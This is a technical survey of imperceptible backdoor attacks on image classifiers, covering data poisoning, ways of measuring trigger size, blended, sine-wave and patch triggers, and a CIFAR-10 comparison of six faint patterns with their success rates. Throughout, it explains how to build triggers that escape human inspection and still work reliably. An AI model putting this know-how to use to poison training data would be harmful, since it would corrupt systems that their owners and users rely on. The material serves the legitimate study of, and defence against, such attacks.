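# Imperceptible Backdoor Triggers in Image Classifiers: Global and Local Patterns, Small Perturbations and 8-Bit Pixels

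## What a faint trigger is and how its size is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "automobile" or "truck". To build one, a training algorithm adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until the network's labels match those on a large set of example pictures. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in the classifier. The classifier still labels ordinary images as it should, but it assigns an image to a class the attacker chose whenever the image contains a particular change, called the trigger or backdoor pattern.

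NIST (2025), the US standards institute, names BadNets as the first backdoor attack. Gu and colleagues published it in 2017, and its trigger was a small visible patch. Researchers have since built triggers that a person would not notice. Some shift pixels all over the picture by a step or two on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Others change only a handful of pixels, but by much more. Which change is smaller depends on how size is measured.

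### Planting the rule

Attackers usually use data poisoning. They take images from one or more source classes, add the trigger to each, change the labels to the target class and mix the results with the clean images in the training set. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a simple and quite visible trigger, a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom-right corner of randomly chosen images, each relabelled as class 0. The poisoning rate, which is the share of training images that carry the trigger, was 5, 10 or 20 per cent.

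Faint triggers are also planted by adding mislabelled pictures to the training data. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, took 1,000 pictures of automobiles from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They added a trigger to each picture, labelled it "truck" and put it among the 50,000 clean training images, for a poisoning rate of about 2 per cent.

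Nothing in the training procedure has to change. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a single sum over the clean images D and the poisoned images B:

minimise over Θ: Σ loss(f(x; Θ), y), for all (x, y) in D ∪ B

Here f is the classifier, Θ its weights, x an image and y its label. Nearly all the terms in the sum come from clean images, so the network still has to learn to tell automobiles from trucks. The poisoned images are automobiles labeled "truck", and the trigger is the only feature they share that clean automobiles lack. A large network has enough capacity to also learn to classify automobiles with the trigger as trucks, and doing so lowers the sum.

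The attacker has two aims, a high attack success rate and an unchanged clean accuracy. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define both as probabilities over test images, with T(x) for the image x with the trigger and t for the target class:

attack success rate = Pr( f(T(x)) = t )

clean accuracy = Pr( f(x) = y )

The second aim protects the first, since an owner who tests the classifier on clean images will find nothing wrong with it. The success rate depends on which test images are counted. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with a single source class, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis counted only images from that class. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, count images from every class except the target. If target-class images are included, a classifier without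 a backdoor already scores about 10 per cent on ten equally common classes, because it labels those images correctly.

### Who might look at the images

A faint trigger is useful to an attacker only if someone might look at the images. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes two ways the attack can happen. In the first, the victim downloads a dataset that the attacker has poisoned and trains on it. In the second, the victim has clean data but too little computing power, so an outside party trains the classifier and returns it with a backdoor.

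Who can catch the attacker depends on who trains the classifier. According to Guo and colleagues, whoever uses the finished classifier can inspect incoming images, and a victim who does the training can also inspect the training images. They therefore require poisoned images to be as hard as possible to tell from clean ones when the victim does the training. When the attacker does the training, only the user can notice the attack, which at the pixel level means spotting a triggered image as it arrives.

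They also draw the stricter conclusion that the same requirement rules out relabelling in most cases, because wrong labels are easy to spot. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, likewise hold that relabelled images are easier for a human inspector to notice. Their own attack is clean-label, meaning that the poisoned images come from the target class and keep their correct labels.

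The objection to relabelling is sound, but it probably applies less strongly to a faint trigger than to a visible one. Someone who finds an automobile labelled "truck" will suspect a careless labeller, but if that picture and the next mislabelled one both have a white square in the corner, they will suspect tampering. Guo and colleagues themselves allow relabelling when the poisoning rate is very low. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people who tried to spot the pattern by picking one poisoned image out of five did no better than chance.

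### Adding a pattern or pasting a patch

Write the image x as a list of pixel values, and the trigger v as a list of the same length. Additive embedding adds the two and clips the result:

m(x; v) = [x + v], clipped to the valid range

Clipping sets any sum above the largest allowed value to that value, and any sum below zero to zero. For example, a pixel at 254 with 3 added becomes 255. Part of the pattern can therefore be lost in very bright and very dark areas.

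Patch replacement needs a mask M as well, a grid of ones and zeros that marks where the patch goes. In row i and column j, the poisoned image x′ has

x′ᵢⱼ = vᵢⱼ where Mᵢⱼ = 1, and x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ where Mᵢⱼ = 0

A patch replaces the pixels under it, so it looks the same on every picture, but the size of the change depends on what was underneath. A white square changes a white wall by 0 and a black tyre by the full 255. Additive embedding adds the same change to every picture, apart from clipping, so the resulting pixel values differ. This suits faint triggers because the attacker can fix the size of the change beforehand.

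Both methods are easy to confuse with adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly so that a classifier misclassifies it, even though nobody has tampered with the classifier's training. The attacker computes the change for that one image, which requires the classifier itself or a surrogate model that the attacker has trained to stand in for it. In a basic backdoor attack, the attacker chooses one pattern or patch before training starts and reuses it on any image from the source classes. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the classifier, but must control both training and test data. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both.

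Xiang and colleagues note in the detection paper that, for a classifier without a backdoor, a single change that makes it assign every image of one class to another class has to be much larger than a change fitted to one image. A poisoned classifier has learned to respond to the shared change, so that change can be small.

### Pixel values on two scales

An 8-bit colour image stores three whole numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Each number has eight bits, so it can take 2⁸ = 256 values, from 0 to 255. One step on this scale is called a grey level in all three channels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 numbers.

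Neural-network software usually rescales pixel values from the 0–255 range to the 0–1 range. For example, the *ToTensor* function in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, divides the values in an 8-bit image by 255. One grey level is then 1/255, or about 0.0039, and papers quote trigger sizes on either scale. An 8-bit file can hold only the values 0, 1/255, 2/255 and so on up to 1, so an attacker who computes a trigger in finer decimals has to round it before saving.

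Many training set-ups then normalise the image by subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation. After that, pixel values no longer translate directly into grey levels. For attacks that generate their trigger on unnormalised pixels, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, therefore normalise the image only just before it enters the network, so that a limit on the trigger's size can still be read in grey levels.

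### Four measures of size

For a trigger v with n values v₁ to vₙ, the common measures are these:

- L0 norm: ‖v‖₀ = the number of values that are not zero
- L2 norm: ‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²)
- L-infinity norm: ‖v‖∞ = the largest |vᵢ|, also called the amplitude
- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), in decibels: 10 · log₁₀(P² / MSE), where MSE = (v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²) / n is the mean squared change and P is the top of the scale, 255 or 1

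A higher PSNR means a fainter trigger, as does a lower value on any of the other three measures. For example, suppose a grey strip of three pixels has the values 100, 180 and 60. One trigger adds (+2, −1, +2), giving 102, 179 and 62. Another adds (0, 0, +3), giving 100, 180 and 63.

| Measure | (+2, −1, +2) | (0, 0, +3) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3 | 1 |
| L2 | 3 | 3 |
| L-infinity | 2 | 3 |
| PSNR | 43.4 dB | 43.4 dB |

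The second trigger is smaller by L0, the first is smaller by L-infinity, and the two are equal by L2 and PSNR. Rescaling pixel values to run from 0 to 1 divides the L2 and L-infinity figures by 255 and leaves L0 and PSNR unchanged. Triggers with the same L2 norm can differ far more in a real picture than in a strip of three pixels. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2 grey levels gives an L2 norm of about 111, the same as changing a single value by 111 grey levels.

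For images of the same size, PSNR is the L2 norm on a logarithmic scale, so triggers with equal L2 norms have equal PSNRs. But PSNR averages the squared change over all n values in the image, so the same change gives a higher PSNR on a larger image. Tajalli and colleagues measured an attack called DFBA, whose trigger is a patch of fixed size. Its L2 norm was almost the same on CIFAR-10 (2.99) as on Imagenette pictures of 80 × 80 pixels (3.05). Its PSNR rose from 25.3 to 33.1 decibels because the larger pictures had more untouched pixels around the patch, not because the patch was fainter. Attackers also use PSNR as a design limit. For example, *IU* (2026) uses a PSNR threshold in training to control how visible the trigger is.

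A colour pixel has three values, so changing one pixel in all three channels counts as three under the L0 formula, but a paper that refers to "a few pixels" may count it as one.

### Global and local patterns

In the reverse-engineering paper, Xiang and colleagues describe two kinds of faint trigger, distinguished by which norm is small. A global pattern covers the whole image, so its L0 norm is large, but it stays hidden because its L-infinity norm is very small. A local pattern stays hidden because its L0 norm is small. It changes only a few pixels, but may change them strongly and so have a large L-infinity norm.

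The detection paper by Xiang and colleagues includes a global trigger that resembled a chessboard and raised every other pixel in all three channels, changing 1,536 of the image's 3,072 values. Its L2 norm was 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so each changed value rose by about 0.0051, or 1.3 grey levels. A change of that size was possible only because the experiment allowed fractional pixel values. A local trigger in the same paper changed four pixels, each in a single channel, with an L2 norm of 0.6, so each changed value moved by about 0.3, or some 77 grey levels. The PSNR is about 49 decibels for the global trigger and about 39 for the local one, which means that the local trigger distorted the image more even though it changed only four values. Xiang and colleagues also judged the local trigger easier to see. They called the global pattern imperceptible even under careful inspection,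 and said that a person could make out the local one only by careful scrutiny.

L2 does not always rank the two kinds that way. Tajalli and colleagues compared the BadNets patch with a picture blended over the whole image, both on CIFAR-10. Neither trigger was especially faint. The patch had the smaller L2 norm (2.84 against 4.92) but a much larger L-infinity norm (0.811 against 0.191), so saying that one trigger is smaller than another means little without naming the norm.

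### What the eye misses

None of these measures depends on where in the picture the changes are. Shuffling a trigger's values among the pixels leaves all four figures the same, though the result may look quite different. Scores such as SSIM and LPIPS are designed to match human judgement more closely.

Human vision is most sensitive to patterns that repeat a few times per degree of visual angle, and its sensitivity falls steeply as the pattern gets finer. On a desktop monitor with pixels a quarter of a millimetre wide, seen from 60 centimetres, a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next repeats about 20 times per degree. The eye needs far more contrast to see a pattern this fine, and a step of one or two grey levels provides very little. The same step is easier to see when it covers broad patches of a smooth background.

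Enlarging the image makes the alternating pattern easier to see. When enlarged eight times, the pattern repeats between two and three times per degree of visual angle, close to the frequency the eye sees best. A thumbnail on a printed page is therefore weak evidence that a trigger is invisible, so *IU* includes enlarged copies of its example images.

The second effect is masking. Texture such as grass, fur or gravel already varies from pixel to pixel, so it hides a small extra variation of similar fineness that would be visible on a clear sky. Local patterns depend on masking more than global ones do. A pixel that is off by 77 grey levels in one channel can stand out as a coloured dot against a plain wall but is very hard to find among leaves.

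## Visible triggers made fainter: patches, blended pictures and sine waves

Many faint triggers derive from two 2017 attacks. One put a small bright mark in a corner of the picture, and the other blended a second picture into the entire image. Both are still standard baselines, and Tajalli and colleagues measured them again in 2026. The obvious way to hide either trigger is to make it fainter, but in early experiments the attacker usually had to poison more images to compensate.

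### The corner mark and the blended picture

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. That corner is always dark in clean images, so they could not set off the backdoor by accident. With the single pixel, the researchers tested all 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong label. In the worst case, the network failed to give the attacker's chosen label for 0.09 per cent of triggered images, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

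A one-pixel trigger in a greyscale image is the smallest possible by the L0 norm, but its amplitude is close to the largest possible, and a white dot on a black background is easy to see. An advantage of visible marks is that they work on real objects. Gu and colleagues also trained a traffic-sign detector to classify stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

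Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a picture t into the image x:

x′ = (1 − a)x + a·t

Blending changes each pixel value by x′ − x = a(t − x), where the blend ratio a is between 0 and 1, so no value can change by more than 255a. That limit is 51 grey levels at a ratio of 0.2 and about 5 at 0.02. At the smallest ratios, the change disappears when software rounds the result to whole grey levels. Unlike additive embedding, blending changes each picture by a different amount, and it changes nothing where t and x are equal.

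They tried two pictures as t, a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise with every pixel value drawn evenly from 0 to 255. The victim was a face recogniser trained on some 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Poisoned images carried the label of a target person, and an attack counted as a success only if the network gave that person a probability above 0.85. These are the success rates, in per cent, for the smallest and largest numbers of poisoned images:

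| Blended picture | Ratio in training | Poisoned images | Test ratio 0.1 | Test ratio 0.2 | Test ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.3 | 83.0 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 1,154 | 94.0 | 99.9 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 24.2 | 75.4 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 1,154 | 94.2 | 100.0 | – |
| Noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3.4 | 38.5 | 68.9 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1,154 | 44.9 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
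| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.8 | 53.7 | 97.4 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.2 | 93.2 | 100.0 |

In every row, the trigger worked better when it was stronger at test. The network could learn the cartoon from a change of at most 5 grey levels, provided the attacker used a stronger version at test. Using a weaker trigger at test than in training was risky. Noise at 0.1 usually failed on networks trained with noise at 0.2, even with 1,154 poisoned images, while it worked about three times as often on networks trained at 0.1.

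Part of the reason lies in the network's first layer, where each filter computes a weighted sum of pixel values. Write w for the filter's weights and v for an additive trigger, and suppose the trigger at test is c times as strong as in training:

w·(x + cv) = w·x + c(w·v)

The picture's contribution stays the same, while the trigger's is multiplied by c. With blending, the picture's contribution shrinks instead, which helps the attacker further. Later layers are not linear, so this sum doesn't determine the whole network's output, but it may explain why a stronger trigger at test time tends to help.

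### Turning down the contrast of a patch

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) made a corner patch fainter, much as a low blend ratio does with the cartoon. They started with a 3 × 3 pattern of black and white pixels in a corner of CIFAR-10 pictures. Instead of pasting it over the image, they added a fixed amplitude to all three channels wherever the pattern was white, subtracted it wherever the pattern was black, and clipped the result. An amplitude of 255 reproduces the original patch, because clipping then sends every value to 0 or 255. If no value needs clipping, an amplitude of 16 changes 27 values by 16 grey levels each, which gives an L2 norm of about 83 and a PSNR of about 44.6 decibels.

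The attack was clean-label, so only pictures from the target class carried the patch. This makes the rule much harder to plant, because a network can recognise a picture of a dog labelled "dog" without the patch. When Turner and colleagues put the full-contrast patch on a quarter of the target class and changed nothing else, the attack passed 50 per cent success for only one of the ten classes.

They therefore made the poisoned pictures harder to recognise before adding the patch. They used a surrogate model to compute an adversarial perturbation for each picture, with an L2 norm of at most 300. At that limit, the perturbation's L2 norm is more than three times that of the amplitude-16 patch, so most of the change to a poisoned picture came from the perturbation rather than the trigger.

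With "dog" as the target class, they compared amplitudes of 16, 32, 64 and 255. When 75 dog pictures (1.5 per cent of the class) carried the patch, the three fainter versions failed. With 300 pictures (6 per cent), all four worked. Success rose by about the same amount with each doubling of amplitude from 16 to 64, then stayed about level up to 255. With enough poisoned images, a patch at a quarter of full contrast therefore worked almost as well as one at full contrast. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the same work, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry chose 32 as a compromise between faintness and success, and found that it worked for all ten classes once 6 per cent of the target class carried it.

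They also trained networks on a patch with an amplitude of 16 and tested them with the full-contrast patch. Wherever the faint patch had succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time, the full-contrast patch succeeded essentially every time. This large gain is available only to an attacker who expects nobody to look at the test images.

Chen and colleagues had also used a fainter trigger in training than at test, which let them use a physical object as the trigger. They blended a pair of glasses into training faces at a ratio of 0.2, which is hard to notice, and used a ratio of 1 at test, which looks the same as a person wearing the glasses. With medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate above 90 per cent. The same number gave only 7.25 per cent with large black-framed reading glasses, perhaps because thin frames cover less of the face. With 577 poisoned images,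 the rate was above 90 per cent for every pair.

Real glasses were less dependable. Five volunteers posed for photographs, some of which the attacker added to the edited training images. For two volunteers, 40 poisoned images were enough for real sunglasses to work every time, but for the other three the success rate stayed below 100 per cent even with 200.

### The size and place of a patch

An attacker can also make a patch less noticeable by shrinking it. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained more than ten thousand backdoored networks, using square patches in five positions and three colours. The patches were 4, 6 or 8 per cent as wide as the picture and were added to 0.5 to 2 per cent of the training images. For most networks, they started with a model already trained on other pictures and retrained little more than its last layer. This is common practice, and it makes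 a backdoor harder to plant than training from scratch does.

Patch size mattered more than the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent of the images poisoned, one network's attack success rate rose from 40 to over 90 per cent when a black patch grew from 6 to 8 per cent of the picture's side. On MNIST, another network's rate stayed near 10 per cent with the two smaller sizes of a white patch, which may mean there was no backdoor, since MNIST has ten classes. With the largest size, the rate reached as much as 80 per cent.

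The best position for a patch varied by dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, all but the largest patches worked worse in the middle of the picture than in a corner. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, patches rarely worked outside the middle. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because the subject usually sits in the centre of MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures but not of TinyImageNet ones. The effect of a patch's colour depended on the background. A black patch in the corner of a digit picture did poorly, as one would expect, since the background there is already black.

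Every patch in these experiments was opaque, so the study did not test transparency, and the amplitude tests by Turner and colleagues remain the closer evidence on it. Abad and colleagues also tested an attack called SSBA, which computes a different faint change for each picture and spreads it over the whole image. At the highest poisoning rate, 2 per cent, SSBA reached at most 90 per cent, against 99 per cent for the opaque patch. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, it reached at most 50 per cent.

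### Why a corner patch has to survive cropping

Training software often randomly flips pictures left to right and crops them slightly to make the training data more varied. This process, called data augmentation, happens after the attacker has added the trigger, so cropping can cut off a corner patch.

Turner and colleagues used random flips and random crops of two pixels. If each crop shifts the picture by between −2 and +2 pixels in each direction, with every shift equally likely, three of the five vertical shifts keep all three rows of the patch, and three of the five horizontal shifts keep all three columns. The whole patch therefore remains in 9 of 25 cases, or 36 per cent, and in half of those the flip has moved it to the opposite corner. In the worst case, one of the patch's nine pixels remains. At test time, however, the attacker presents the whole patch in its original place.

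With augmentation, the one-corner patch failed almost completely. Turner and colleagues then put a copy in each of the four corners, mirrored so that a left-to-right flip leaves the arrangement unchanged. A shift in any direction can cut off at most three of the copies, so at least one always stays whole. With "frog" as the target class, this version succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time once 6 per cent of the images in that class carried it.

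Without augmentation, one corner and four corners did about equally well, so the larger area does not explain the improvement. Augmentation raised the success of the four-corner version. Turner and colleagues conjecture that this happens because flipped and cropped pictures are harder to classify, which makes the network rely on the patch. However, four copies change four times as many values as one, which doubles the L2 norm and lowers the PSNR by about 6 decibels.

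### Ramps and sine waves

A pattern that covers the whole picture loses little to a small crop. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, used two very simple ones, in an attack that was also clean-label. For a picture with m columns, the value they added in column j was the same in every row:

ramp: v(i, j) = jΔ/m

sine wave: v(i, j) = Δ·sin(2πjf/m)

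Here Δ is the amplitude and f is the number of waves across the picture. Barni and colleagues added the ramp to MNIST digits, where it gradually brightens the dark background from left to right. At Δ = 30, each column is about one grey level brighter than the last, so moving the picture by two columns changes the added values by only about two grey levels. They added the sine wave to 16 classes of German traffic signs, in all three colour channels, with f = 6 and Δ = 20. Moving a sine wave sideways does not change its wavelength. The attack still worked when they trained with standard augmentation.

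They judged the ramp invisible on digits up to Δ = 40, and the sine wave almost invisible on traffic signs. The ramp did not work on the signs because the network had trouble detecting such a gentle slope in a textured image.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The attacker poisoned 30 per cent of the target digit's training images or 20 per cent of the target sign's. *A New backdoor attack in CNNs by training set corruption* averages its traffic-sign figures over the seven classes that were easiest to attack, so they overstate the trigger's success across all classes.

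| Target class | Δ in training | Same Δ at test | Δ = 40 at test | Δ = 60 at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 30 | 71 | 79 | 88 |
| Digit 4 | 30 | 67 | 75 | 86 |
| Digit 7 | 30 | 49 | 61 | 77 |
| Digit 9 | 30 | 73 | 79 | 88 |
| Speed limit (class 1) | 20 | 73 | 79 | 83 |
| Speed limit (class 3) | 20 | 39 | 76 | 87 |
| Prohibition (class 7) | 20 | 52 | 83 | 93 |
| Danger (class 13) | 20 | 26 | 60 | 78 |

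Like attacks with blended pictures and patches, the sine-wave attack works better when the attacker makes the trigger stronger at test time than it was in training. For some traffic signs, the attack barely worked if the trigger stayed faint at test time.

The share of images poisoned also mattered a great deal. At Δ = 30, poisoning 20 per cent of the target digit's images gave a success rate of only 23 per cent for digit 4 and 28 per cent for digit 7. Poisoning 40 per cent raised these rates to 69 and 70 per cent. Barni and colleagues point out that an attacker can poison too many images, because the trigger should be enough to make the network choose the target class, but the network must still recognise that class without it. When Turner and colleagues put their patch on every picture of a class, the network got clean pictures of that class wrong.

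### Smooth patterns and fine ones

An amplitude of 20 grey levels is large for a faint trigger. It is more visible in a sine wave than in a pattern that changes randomly from pixel to pixel, because the eye blends neighbouring pixels and random changes partly cancel. Averaging over k pixels shrinks independent random changes by a factor of √k, which is a factor of four for a 4 × 4 block, but it doesn't shrink a change that is the same across the block.

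At a ratio of 0.2, Chen and colleagues could plainly see the Hello Kitty cartoon as a watermark, while the noise was still hard to notice. The noise changes pixels by about 15 grey levels either way (one standard deviation), which averages out to under 4 over a 4 × 4 block. It also pulls the whole picture towards mid-grey, which looks like a slight haze with no outline. A white part of the cartoon over mid-grey skin raises the pixels it covers by about 25, and its edges trace a recognisable shape.

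Barni's sine wave lies between these extremes. It repeats every 5.3 pixels, or about 8 times per degree of visual angle on the monitor described earlier, which is closer to the frequencies the eye sees best than a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. The eye is also less sensitive to very gradual changes, so a very smooth trigger can be hard to see. The ramp has no edges and never repeats, which is probably why it could reach 40 grey levels unnoticed.

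Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, compared a sine wave with a fine pattern called a low-variance trigger. To make the fine pattern, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of pictures varies most and least. They took a picture from outside the training set and kept only the part along the directions of least variation. That part is largely fine detail, because photographs vary mostly in broad areas of light and dark.

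They blended each pattern in at the highest ratio they could use before the change became completely obvious. This was 0.1 for the sine wave and 0.5 for the low-variance trigger. The ratios are not amplitudes, since the two patterns had different strengths to begin with, but the gap fits the idea that fine detail is easier to hide. The number of poisoned images was a tenth of the target class's size. The table gives success rates in per cent, with an opaque black square for comparison:

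| Pictures | Network | Sine wave | Low-variance | Black square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 90 | 55 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet | 63 | 6 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet-Mobile | 79 | 16 | 67 |
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 24 | 26 | 75 |
| Flowers | NasNet | 18 | 6 | 65 |
| Flowers | NasNet-Mobile | 14 | 12 | 33 |

On CIFAR-10, the sine wave worked better than the low-variance trigger on every network. The low-variance trigger was easier to hide from people but harder for the networks to learn. Neither worked well on the larger Flowers photographs. Both patterns were more effective at higher blend ratios, and most effective when they were plainly visible. Truong and colleagues also retrained each network briefly on clean pictures. Afterwards, neither pattern succeeded more than 8 per cent of the time, though whole-image triggers sometimes survived at high enough ratios.

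Fine patterns are not always harder to learn. Chen and colleagues repeated their attack on VGG-Face, a face recogniser whose earlier layers had been trained on clean faces and were kept fixed, so the poisoned images could affect only the last layer. The cartoon, blended at a ratio of 0.05 in training and 0.2 at test, needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach 92.7 per cent. The noise, blended at 0.2 in training and 0.5 at test, reached 99.86 per cent with 11 poisoned images.

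## Two global and four local patterns compared on CIFAR-10

The earlier experiments used different pictures, networks and poisoning rates, so their success rates do not show which kind of faint pattern works best. In the reverse-engineering paper, Xiang and colleagues ran the same test on six patterns. They needed varied attacks to test a defence, and first trained classifiers without any defence to check that the attacks worked. They also kept every pixel to whole grey levels, as a real attacker must.

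Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, describe two measures of an attack's strength: the poisoning rate and the signal-to-noise ratio of the poisoned images, with the trigger counted as noise. In the six-pattern test, the triggers vary a great deal in size and shape, while the poisoning rate hardly varies.

### The six patterns

| Pattern | Shape | Channels | Change in grey levels |
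|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chessboard over the whole image | All three | 2 |
| B | Lattice over the whole image | All three | 3 |
| C | Cross | All three | 70 |
| D | Square | First only | 80 |
| E | Four scattered pixels | One for each pixel | 80 to 96, up or down |
| F | L shape | All three | 70 |

Pattern A raises every other pixel. Pattern B, which comes from an earlier attack, raises a pixel only if its row and column numbers are both even, counting from 0. That makes one pixel in every 2 × 2 block, half as many as in A.

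For each of the cross, the square and the L, the attacker picks a random position once and uses it for every poisoned image. For E, the attacker also picks each pixel's channel, direction and amplitude at random and keeps them fixed.

The chessboard and the four scattered pixels come from the detection paper by Xiang and colleagues, where the chessboard's step was 1.3 grey levels. An 8-bit file stores only whole levels, so the step had to be 1 or 2, and the new test used 2.

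### How large the patterns are

The reverse-engineering paper does not state which channels A and B change, but the same researchers changed all three in their other papers. On that reading, A changes 1,536 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 2 grey levels each:

L2 = 2 · √1,536 = 78.4 grey levels, or 0.31 on the 0–1 scale

MSE = 1,536 · 2² / 3,072 = 2, so PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / 2) = 45.1 dB

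The paper shows patterns C, D and F in pictures, without pixel counts. A cross needs at least five pixels and an L at least three. The square's size in the table, 2 × 2 pixels, is an assumption that matches the size the same researchers used in a later paper.

| Pattern | Changed values | Amplitude | L2, 0–1 scale | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,536 | 2 | 0.31 | 45.1 dB |
| B | 768 | 3 | 0.33 | 44.6 dB |
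| C | 15 or more | 70 | 1.06 or more | 34.3 dB or less |
| D | 4 | 80 | 0.63 | 38.9 dB |
| E | 4 | 80 to 96 | 0.63 to 0.75 | 37.3 to 38.9 dB |
| F | 9 or more | 70 | 0.82 or more | 36.6 dB or less |

The chessboard has half the L2 norm of the square and one fortieth of its amplitude, although it changes 384 times as many values. However, the sum of absolute changes is larger for the chessboard, at 3,072 grey levels compared with 320 for the square.

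The L2 norm of a pattern that changes k values by the same amount a is a√k. If the attacker spreads a pattern over more values at a fixed L2 norm, its amplitude falls in proportion to 1/√k. A chessboard with the same norm as the square could have an amplitude of about 4 grey levels, and pattern A worked with half that amplitude.

These figures hold only for small pictures. On a larger picture, the square still changes four values, while the chessboard changes half of all values. The chessboard therefore has the larger L2 norm once the picture is more than about 65 pixels wide. At 96 × 96 pixels, its norm is 0.92 and the square's is 0.63, though the chessboard's amplitude is still 2. At that size, the square's PSNR rises to 48.5 decibels, while the chessboard's is 45.1 at any size.

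The figures also assume that no pixel clips. Clipping reduces the chessboard's change to a pixel by at most 2 grey levels, and only where the pixel was already at 254 or 255. An increase of 70 is reduced on any pixel above 185, and on a white car door at 240 it shrinks to 15. The strength of a local pattern therefore varies more from picture to picture than its nominal amplitude suggests.

### One set-up for 18 attacks

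For each pattern, Xiang and colleagues built three attacks, with one, three and nine source classes. They poisoned 500, 200 and 60 images per source class respectively, for totals of 500, 600 and 540, or 1.0 to 1.2 per cent of the training set. They removed the clean original of each poisoned image from the training set, because a real attacker would probably start from images that the victim does not have.

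The researchers trained two networks on each of the 18 poisoned training sets. Both were ResNets, a common design in which each block of layers adds its result to its own input. The wide network had 64 to 512 filters per layer, and the compact one had 16 to 64. The attacker had no control over the network design or the training process.

Training included random crops, flips and rotations, which affect global and local patterns differently. Flipping a picture 32 pixels wide moves every pixel from an even column to an odd one or the reverse, so the flipped chessboard raises exactly the pixels that the original left unchanged. Shifting it by one pixel does the same. Apart from the edges, flips and shifts therefore produce only two versions of the chessboard and four of the lattice, whereas a cross can appear in dozens of positions. But rotation breaks up the regular grid, and the filters in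 these networks respond to a shape wherever it appears, so having fewer versions may help the global patterns only a little.

### Success rates

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. Each rate comes from one trained network and covers only test images from the source classes.

| Pattern | Wide, 1 source | Wide, 3 | Wide, 9 | Compact, 1 source | Compact, 3 | Compact, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
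| A, chessboard | 99.2 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| B, lattice | 97.3 | 98.5 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 91.0 | 97.7 |
| C, cross | 98.9 | 99.3 | 98.4 | 96.4 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| D, square | 96.2 | 99.5 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 99.5 | 86.5 |
| E, four pixels | 97.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 96.0 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| F, L shape | 86.1 | 94.2 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.5 | 87.6 |

The chessboard was the most reliable pattern, with rates between 98.8 and 99.5 per cent. The L was the weakest, with 86.1 to 94.2 per cent. Two local patterns, the four pixels and the cross, averaged 98.4 and 98.1 per cent, better than the global lattice at 96.9 per cent.

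Larger perturbations were not always more successful either. The L did worse than the four scattered pixels in every column, although it changes more values and has a larger L2 norm. The choice of classes may be part of the reason, because Xiang and colleagues picked them arbitrarily for each pattern. In the attacks with one source class, the L had to make the classifier label cats as ships, the lattice automobiles as horses, and the square ships as cats. The chessboard had to make it label automobiles as trucks, which is probably easier because the two look alike.

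Only the chessboard and the cross have the same source and target classes. Both are meant to make the classifier label images as "truck", either automobiles alone or all nine other classes. The chessboard led by 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points in the four comparisons between them. A change of 2 grey levels across the whole picture therefore worked at least as well as a change of 70 on a small cross.

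Chance accounts for some of the smaller gaps. In the detection paper, Xiang and colleagues trained 25 networks on each kind of attack, with new random choices each time. The four-pixel trigger succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time with a spread of ±3.5 points, and the chessboard 97.4 per cent with a spread of ±1.4. A gap of a point or two between single networks therefore means little. Chance is a less likely explanation for the L's lower rates, because all six are below 95 per cent.

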